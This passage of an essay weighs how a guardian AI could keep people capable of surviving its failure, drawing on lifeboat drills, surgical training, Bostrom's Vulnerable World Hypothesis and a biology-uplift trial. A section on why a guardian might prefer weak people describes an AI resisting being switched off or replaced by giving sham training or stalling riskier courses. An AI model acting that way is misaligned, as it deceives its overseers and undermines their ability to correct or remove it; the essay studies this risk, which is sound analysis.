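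People who worried that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted somewhat less of it. Each extra point of trust, on a five-point scale, went with an increase in desired automation about six times as large as the decrease that went with each extra point of worry. Residents would presumably trust a guardian with a perfect record, so they might delegate far more than these respondents would. People who had already used AI for a task also wanted more of that task automated. They may have become dependent on the AI, but they may instead have found it useful, or have been keener to delegate before they tried it.

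The respondents judged imagined tasks rather than working systems, and they were unusually comfortable with AI. All had used it, and 88% called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about it. The survey did not measure views on losing a skill or having to practise one. A person can sensibly want an AI to book all her flights and also want her town to be able to treat its own water, but the survey would record only the first wish.

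### Schools, juries and armies

Free societies already compel people to give up some of their time.

| Compulsion | Who serves | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Schooling | Nearly all children | Around ten years or more |
| Jury service | Adults chosen by lot | Usually days or weeks |
| Conscription | Usually young men | Usually months to a few years |
| Practice one week in four | Any adult the rule covers | Ten years in total, over a working life |

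Jury service imposes little on each person because jurors don't need training, so a court can use new ones for every trial. A waterworks can't change its crew every fortnight, because the work takes training. The jury is a better model for testing, since the river-water test would take each of the 20 adults chosen by lot perhaps a morning. Jury-style service would also suit judging the guardian, because that needs many people with ordinary good sense.

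Conscription is closer to a skill reserve, because it trains people for an emergency that may never come. Mill wrote that much of France's population had served in the army, many as non-commissioned officers, so people who could lead an uprising were easy to find. But conscripts usually serve only once, when they are young, and a country that can recruit enough volunteers may not need them. The United States has relied on volunteers since it ended its draft in 1973.

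These comparisons suggest that a town could reasonably require schooling, occasional tests and, if there weren't enough volunteers, a limited term of service from a few people. None of them supports requiring everyone to practise throughout their lives.

### Volunteers, defaults, promises and lots

The town would do best to start with paid volunteers. If pay attracted too few people, the town could also offer good company or a say in how the plant is run.

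Automatic enrolment could bring in more people. Dworkin's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes employers who enrol workers in a pension automatically and let them leave, which has raised saving. The town could likewise enrol everyone in a training course at 18 and let anyone drop out by saying so. This would probably work less well than it does for pensions, because people can save for years without noticing but would notice having to work a night shift.

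People could also commit themselves in advance. Under the Save More Tomorrow scheme, employees agree to put part of their future pay rises into a pension, which is easier than giving up money they already have. A resident might similarly agree at 25 to join the crew at 30. Since she makes the choice herself, holding her to it is much less paternalistic than conscripting her.

Mill would still have wanted people to be able to withdraw. He cites Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that promises of personal service should bind people only for a limited time, and he doubted that any contract, except one about money, should be impossible to withdraw from. He also thought that someone who encourages others to rely on her takes on a moral obligation to them. A notice period long enough to train a replacement would respect both the freedom to withdraw and this obligation.

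A lottery could fill any places left over. If the town's 16,000 adults each live for 60 years after growing up, about 270 people reach adulthood every year. If nobody volunteered and the town filled all thirty waterworks places by lot for ten-year terms, it would draw three people a year, and about one resident in 90 would ever serve. With two-year terms it would draw 15 a year, and about one in 18 would serve, but the crew would always be largely beginners.

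### Who would carry the burden?

A lottery gives everyone the same chance of serving, but the few chosen do all the work. Other arrangements shift the burden less obviously. If the town lets people pay to avoid service, only those who can't afford to will serve. Mill made the same point about taxing alcohol to discourage drinking, which he said amounts to prohibition for people who can't pay the higher price. High wages also attract mainly those with the fewest other ways to get what they want. An opt-out fills the crew with people who didn't read the form or didn't like to refuse.

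A rule that treats everyone alike can be unfair too. One week in four is a much greater demand on someone who is ill or looks after a parent than on a healthy person with free evenings. The town could excuse such people from operating the plant and still teach them whatever they wanted to learn. It should decide the exemptions itself rather than leave them to the guardian.

Even an all-volunteer crew imposes on people who didn't volunteer, because a water main serves the whole street. Each patient can decide for herself whether to let a human surgeon operate, but the composer drinks the crew's water whether or not she approves of the practice week. If the guardian stops unsafe water before it reaches her, she puts up with little more than low pressure and slow repairs for a quarter of the year. Towns already impose something similar on other road users when they let learner drivers onto the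 road.

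## Does making people capable conflict with protecting them?

A guardian AI whose task is to protect people has two reasons to object to making them more capable. First, practice can be dangerous. Nobody learns to drive without it, but learner drivers sometimes kill people. If the guardian lets people practise when it could do all the driving itself, some will get hurt who would otherwise have been safe. Second, people could use the skills they learn against one another or against the guardian.

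### When practice kills

Seafarers practise with lifeboats so that everyone can get off a sinking ship. The *Review of Lifeboat and Launching Systems' Accidents* (2001), by Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch, covers ten years of accident reports in which lifeboats and their launching gear killed 12 seafarers and injured 87, all during training or testing. The review puts this at 16% of the lives lost on merchant ships, but it also counts 73 other deaths, which would make the share 14%. The British records contained no emergency evacuation by lifeboat.

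Lifeboats are still useful. In 1999 everyone aboard the cruise ship Sun Vista escaped safely in lifeboats, and one bad sinking could kill far more than 12 people. But some crews had reportedly become reluctant to hold drills, which would leave them without the skill to use the boats in a real emergency.

A drill can sometimes leave out its most dangerous part and keep most of its value. Kuba Szymanski, head of the ship managers' association InterManager, counts about 540 deaths from lifeboats and rescue craft over more than 40 years. He explains in *Why lifeboat safety must be taken seriously* that most of the accidents happened in compulsory drills. Many people died while the boat was being lowered, so in 2009 the international shipping regulator agreed that crews needn't be on board for that part unless the captain thinks it necessary. They still have to steer the boat around once it is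 afloat.

Equipment that people use only in drills can also decay without anyone noticing. In 2021 a lifeboat with three crew on board fell into the sea during a drill because a safety device had corroded, according to MAIB's *Lifeboat davit failure on polar research vessel RRS Sir David Attenborough* (2023). The hand-operated valves at the waterworks would need regular maintenance for the same reason.

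Pilots of small twin-engine aircraft have a similar problem when they practise losing an engine just after take-off. They have often done this below 400 feet, where they have little time to recover from a mistake. *A Review of Training Procedures for Simulated Engine Failure after Take-Off Exercises* (2024) reports that two-thirds of the Australian accidents at those heights were fatal, while real engine failures happened at 1,500 feet on average. The two heights aren't quite comparable, because one is measured from the ground and the other from sea level. Still, some pilots may have died rehearsing an emergency that usually happens higher up.

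Experience doesn't remove the danger. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB)'s *Accident highlights risks inherent in simulated engine failures after take-off* describes a flight in which an inspector was checking an airline's chief pilot, who was checking another experienced pilot. They lost control and crashed about 40 seconds after starting the exercise. After a different accident, a flying school began to simulate engine failures only with the throttle, as ATSB's *Operator procedures for simulated engine failures should align with manufacturer guidance* recommends. This lets the pilot restore power quickly. The waterworks crew should likewise be able to reconnect the guardian within a minute.

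Surgical training is harder to make safe, because trainees eventually have to operate on patients. "We want perfection without practice," the surgeon Atul Gawande wrote, as quoted in Harvard Magazine's *The Uncertain Art* (2002). The New York Review of Books reports his argument that "everyone is harmed" if nobody trains for the future. That argument would no longer hold under a guardian that never failed, because patients would never need the next generation of surgeons.

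Hospitals today seem to train surgeons without much harm to patients. *Association of resident training with complication risk*, a meta-analysis of hip and knee replacements, found 7% more complications when trainees took part, a difference that could be due to chance. Deaths were 27% more common, but they were so rare that the true figure could be anywhere from 21% fewer to twice as many. *Association between surgeon experience, level of supervision, and outcomes after hip fracture* covered about 24,000 operations and found that patients were no more likely to die when a trainee operated, with or without supervision. Trainees do make operations longer, by about 49 minutes in *The Impact of Resident Involvement on Surgery for Pelvic Organ Prolapse*, which found no increase in complications but may have been too small to detect one.

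Harder operations take longer to learn, and patients can be harmed in the meantime. In *Learning curve analysis across three surgical eras in Ivor Lewis esophagectomy*, which covers robot-assisted removal of part of the gullet, leaks became less common only after the 45th patient, and severe complications only after the 100th. But good teaching can help. *Structured surgical training in minimally invasive esophagectomy (MIE) increases textbook outcome* found no notable change in complications while a trainee learned a similar keyhole operation beside an experienced surgeon, on selected patients.

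All of these studies compare surgeons with other surgeons. A guardian would presumably be better than any human surgeon, so patients operated on by humans would also be affected by the gap in skill between the best surgeon and the guardian, and that gap wouldn't close after 100 operations.

### Deaths now and lives saved later

Whether practice is worth the deaths it causes depends on the skill. The numbers below are invented and describe a region of a million people. Human surgeons there perform 1,000 operations a year to stay in practice. Five of those patients die, but only one would have died if the guardian had operated, so the practice causes four extra deaths a year. Practice with water and food causes one more death a year. The guardian has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year.

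| Skill | Lives lost to practice each year | Lives saved if the guardian fails | Lives saved per year on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water and food | 1 | 9,500 | 9.5 |
| Surgery | 4 | 500 | 0.5 |
| Both | 5 | 10,000 | 10 |

Together, the two programmes prevent twice as many deaths as they cause, but nearly all the benefit comes from water and food. Surgical practice causes eight times as many deaths as it prevents. The two would be equal only if the guardian had a 1 in 125 chance of failing each year. This region should limit its surgeons' practice to simulators and operations where they are nearly as good as the guardian, and accept worse surgery if the guardian fails.

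Averages also obscure the possibility that surgeons' practice will never save anybody. At this failure rate, the guardian will probably last 200 years, and about 1,000 people will have died from that practice by then. Letting patients volunteer would be fairer, but few would choose a surgeon who is five times as likely to kill them.

Switching the guardian off for a drill is also dangerous, because a threat it would have stopped may arrive during the drill. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an attack that only the guardian could stop. A one-week drill on a random date would have about a 0.02% chance of coinciding with the attack. But attackers who knew the date could wait for it, which could raise the risk to nearly 1%.

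Drawing the date by lot at short notice would help. The town could also disconnect the guardian from its pumps, farms and clinics but leave it watching for attacks. That is probably the best arrangement, though it makes secret help easier, and the town would never rehearse losing its services and protection together.

### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

Some skills are dangerous even when people practise them perfectly. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology. Bostrom thinks humanity has so far avoided a black ball through luck rather than care.

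Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when the stakes are highest. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's population or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade.

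Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Nuclear bombs turned out to need materials that are very hard to produce, so only a few states have such bombs. Bostrom imagines that anybody could have made a nuclear bomb from common materials. Szilard could hardly have kept the secret, because he would have had to tell other physicists why they shouldn't publish. Governments couldn't have confiscated all the materials either. If one person in a million then chose to destroy a city, civilisation would not survive.

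Bostrom concludes that only extremely effective preventive policing could deal with such a technology. In his most extreme example, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software scans for suspicious activity, and "freedom officers" decide whether to intervene. He also warns that surveillance could protect despots and that a world government would be a single point of failure. He takes no position on whether the benefits would outweigh these dangers.

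The hypothesis may be false. Bostrom treats it as an open question, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), he doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable to small groups and points to the dangers of relying too much on governance.

A guardian AI would do the policing that Bostrom describes. While it works, people can learn fairly dangerous skills, because it can stop anyone who starts to misuse them. But the mandate prepares people for the guardian's failure, when they would still have those skills and the guardian could no longer stop anyone from misusing them.

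The number of people with such a skill therefore matters a great deal. Suppose one person in a million would use it for mass murder. If the guardian trains 1,000 people at random, the chance that at least one of them would do so is 0.1%. The chance rises to about 10% if it trains 100,000 people, and to 63% if it trains a million.

### Which skills are dangerous?

Most survival skills are nowhere near this dangerous. The ratings below are rough judgements.

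| Skills | What people could do with them after a failure | Worst likely misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Sanitation, farming, first aid | Prevent most deaths from hunger and dirty water | Harm to a few people |
| Water treatment, electricity, surgery | Keep a town running | Harm to a town |
| Growing and studying germs | Identify new diseases and make vaccines | An epidemic |
| Building AI | Repair the guardian | A rival AI that nobody can control |

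The first two rows cover most of what a town would need in the first year, so most of the mandate carries little danger of misuse. In the last two rows, however, one malicious group could harm the whole world.

Repairing a failed guardian takes the same knowledge as building a rival AI. Engineers who understood the guardian's goals well enough to correct them could also write goals for a rival. If nobody had this knowledge, any failure the guardian couldn't repair on its own would be permanent.

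Goertzel's AI Nanny would face this problem even if it never failed. It must block threatening technologies while people work out how to create its successor, and they would almost certainly learn how to build a rival in the process.

The guardian could carry out the most dangerous steps for people as a service. Bostrom suggests something similar for DNA, which a few closely monitored companies could make to order so that laboratories wouldn't need their own machines. Such a service reduces the danger while it lasts, but people who have never done those steps won't know how to do them when it stops.

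### What AI taught novices in a laboratory

How quickly an AI could spread dangerous skills depends partly on whether beginners can learn laboratory work from it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. From June to August 2025, they worked alone on five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to have only internet access and the other half to also have leading AI models with their safety filters off.

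Few participants completed the core sequence of three tasks, although they had up to 156 hours in the laboratory. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6%).

This is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Given the results, AI could have done anything from cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. People with AI got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 69% of them grew cells, compared with 55% of those without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

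Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may convey hands-on skills better than text does. They also warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The models date from mid-2025, and the participants had only four hours of training in using them. A guardian would be a far better teacher and could demonstrate with robots.

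The trial is reassuring about misuse by beginners in 2025, but it also suggests that people would struggle to learn to make vaccines from manuals after a failure. A reserve of vaccine makers would need a lot of real laboratory practice, which would also make them dangerous.

### Why a guardian might prefer weak people

Capable people can refuse the guardian's help, switch it off or replace it. The guardian could see this as a risk even if it isn't hostile or ambitious. If its only task is to prevent catastrophe, and it expects to do so better than anyone else, it will judge that anything that makes it easier to remove also makes catastrophe more likely.

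Critics of the AI Nanny raised a related worry, citing Steve Omohundro's argument that AI systems will tend to seek resources and power. Goertzel replied that the argument applies to an AI competing with rivals of roughly equal strength, whereas the nanny would be smarter and more powerful than any human. But he added that remaining so for 200 years would be one of its goals, and holding people back is one way to achieve that. The nanny could teach a town to treat its water without threatening its lead, but teaching people to build AI would threaten that lead and could create the equal rivals that Goertzel assumes don't exist.

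A guardian with this motive might offer sham training, or keep finding plausible reasons to postpone the riskier courses, rather than openly refuse to train anyone.

The guardian's worry could still be justified. People might remove a good guardian through malice or by mistake, or they might need to remove a bad one. If the guardian puts the chance that people will wrongly remove it at 1 in 1,000 a year, and the chance that they will need to remove it at 1 in 100,000, it will oppose training them to be self-sufficient. People who put the chance that they will need to remove it at 1 in 100 should insist on the training. The guardian may well predict human behaviour better than people do, but they can trust its estimate of its own faults less than any of its other estimates.

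### Ranking, capping or trading off

Designers would have to tell the guardian how to weigh protection against self-sufficiency. Suppose it can choose among four training programmes (the numbers are again invented).

| Programme | Catastrophes from misuse per 100,000 years | Chance that people cope if the guardian fails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% |
| Basic: sanitation, farming and water | 0.1 | 60% |
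| Broad: also surgery and chemistry | 1 | 75% |
| Full: also work with germs and AI building | 100 | 80% |

The guardian trains nobody if it always puts protection first, because even the basic programme adds a little risk. If it always puts self-sufficiency first, it chooses the full programme, however dangerous that is. With a cap of 5 catastrophes per 100,000 years, the guardian chooses the broad programme.

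A trade-off rule could lead the guardian to choose the basic programme. Suppose the guardian may accept up to 0.01 extra catastrophes for each percentage point added to people's chance of coping. The basic programme easily meets this standard. Moving from the basic programme to the broad one adds 15 points but also 0.9 catastrophes, six times as many as the rule allows.

The rules also respond differently to change. If a war made training more dangerous, a cap could force the guardian to stop its courses just when the guardian itself had become more likely to fail. A trade-off would adjust more gradually, but the result would depend on how the designers weighed catastrophe against self-sufficiency. If they counted a catastrophe as the loss of all future generations, protection would outweigh everything else, and the guardian would again train nobody.

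These results assume that the guardian counts only catastrophes that people cause, but its own failure could also be catastrophic. Suppose it fails 100 times per 100,000 years, and each failure that people can't cope with counts as a catastrophe. The total, including catastrophes from misuse, is then 100 with no training, 40.1 with the basic programme, 26 with the broad one and 120 with the full one. A guardian that always put protection first would now choose the broad programme.

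Much of the conflict therefore disappears if the guardian has to count its own failure among the dangers. The conflict would return if the guardian put its chance of failing at zero, so people should set the failure rate it uses. Heitzig and Potham similarly propose that designers set the chance that a machine stops working.

### Defensive skills, split knowledge and a vetted corps

That still leaves open who, if anyone, should learn to work with dangerous germs or build AI. The guardian could teach only defensive skills. Bostrom recommends "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, such as better monitoring of disease outbreaks. For skills, this would mean teaching people to spot an outbreak, isolate patients and keep water clean, but not to grow the germ. This is a sensible default because it covers most of what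 people need and gives attackers little. But nobody could make a new vaccine or repair the guardian, and Bostrom accepts that the approach can't solve problems where defence is much harder than attack.

Another possibility is to split a dangerous skill among several groups so that none could use it alone. If three groups each know an essential part, and each has a 90% chance of being available after a failure, all three will be available 73% of the time. Training five groups so that any three are enough raises this to 99%, but makes a conspiracy easier. If each group independently has a 1% chance of turning malicious, the chance that at least three turn malicious rises from one in a million to about ten in a million.

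Splitting knowledge between groups works well for a password, but people learn from one another. Groups that rehearse a repair together will pick up each other's parts, and groups that never rehearse may fail when the repair is needed. Simple secrets also get out, as in Bostrom's story, where physicists barred from their field by the government work out why, and scientists abroad make the same discovery independently. Splitting is more promising for skills that take years of practice than for ideas that can be explained in a page.

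The guardian could instead teach the dangerous skills in full to a small, vetted corps. Bostrom thinks that stricter screening of laboratory staff could make a real difference as long as only specialists can use a dangerous technology. But he estimates that halving the number of people who want to cause mass destruction would cut the risk by only perhaps 5 or 10%, because nobody knows whether a disaster would require one such person or thousands. By the same reasoning, training half as many people would help only slightly, and the guardian would have to train far fewer, such as a thousandth as many, to reduce the risk a lot.

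However, a small corps would hold power over everyone else. If the guardian failed, only corps members could decide whether to restart it, what goals to give it and who should get a new vaccine. They could abuse this position out of ordinary ambition, which is far more common than the wish to commit mass murder. In Bostrom's surveillance system, software and other people watch the freedom officers. The guardian could watch the corps too, but only until it failed, which is when the corps would become most powerful.

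Choosing members would also be difficult. A guardian might favour people who trust it, who would be slow to notice if its goals were wrong. A government might favour its supporters. Towns in many countries could nominate candidates, draw members by lot from those who passed the vetting, and require several regional groups to agree before anyone restarted a guardian. A larger corps would be harder for one faction to capture but more likely to include somebody dangerous.

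Other people's ordinary skills would probably limit the corps more than any of these rules. A town that can clean its water and grow its food can refuse the corps' terms and wait, instead of having to accept almost anything in return for a working guardian. The guardian should therefore teach these basic skills widely before anyone sets up such a corps, especially since they also pose the least risk.
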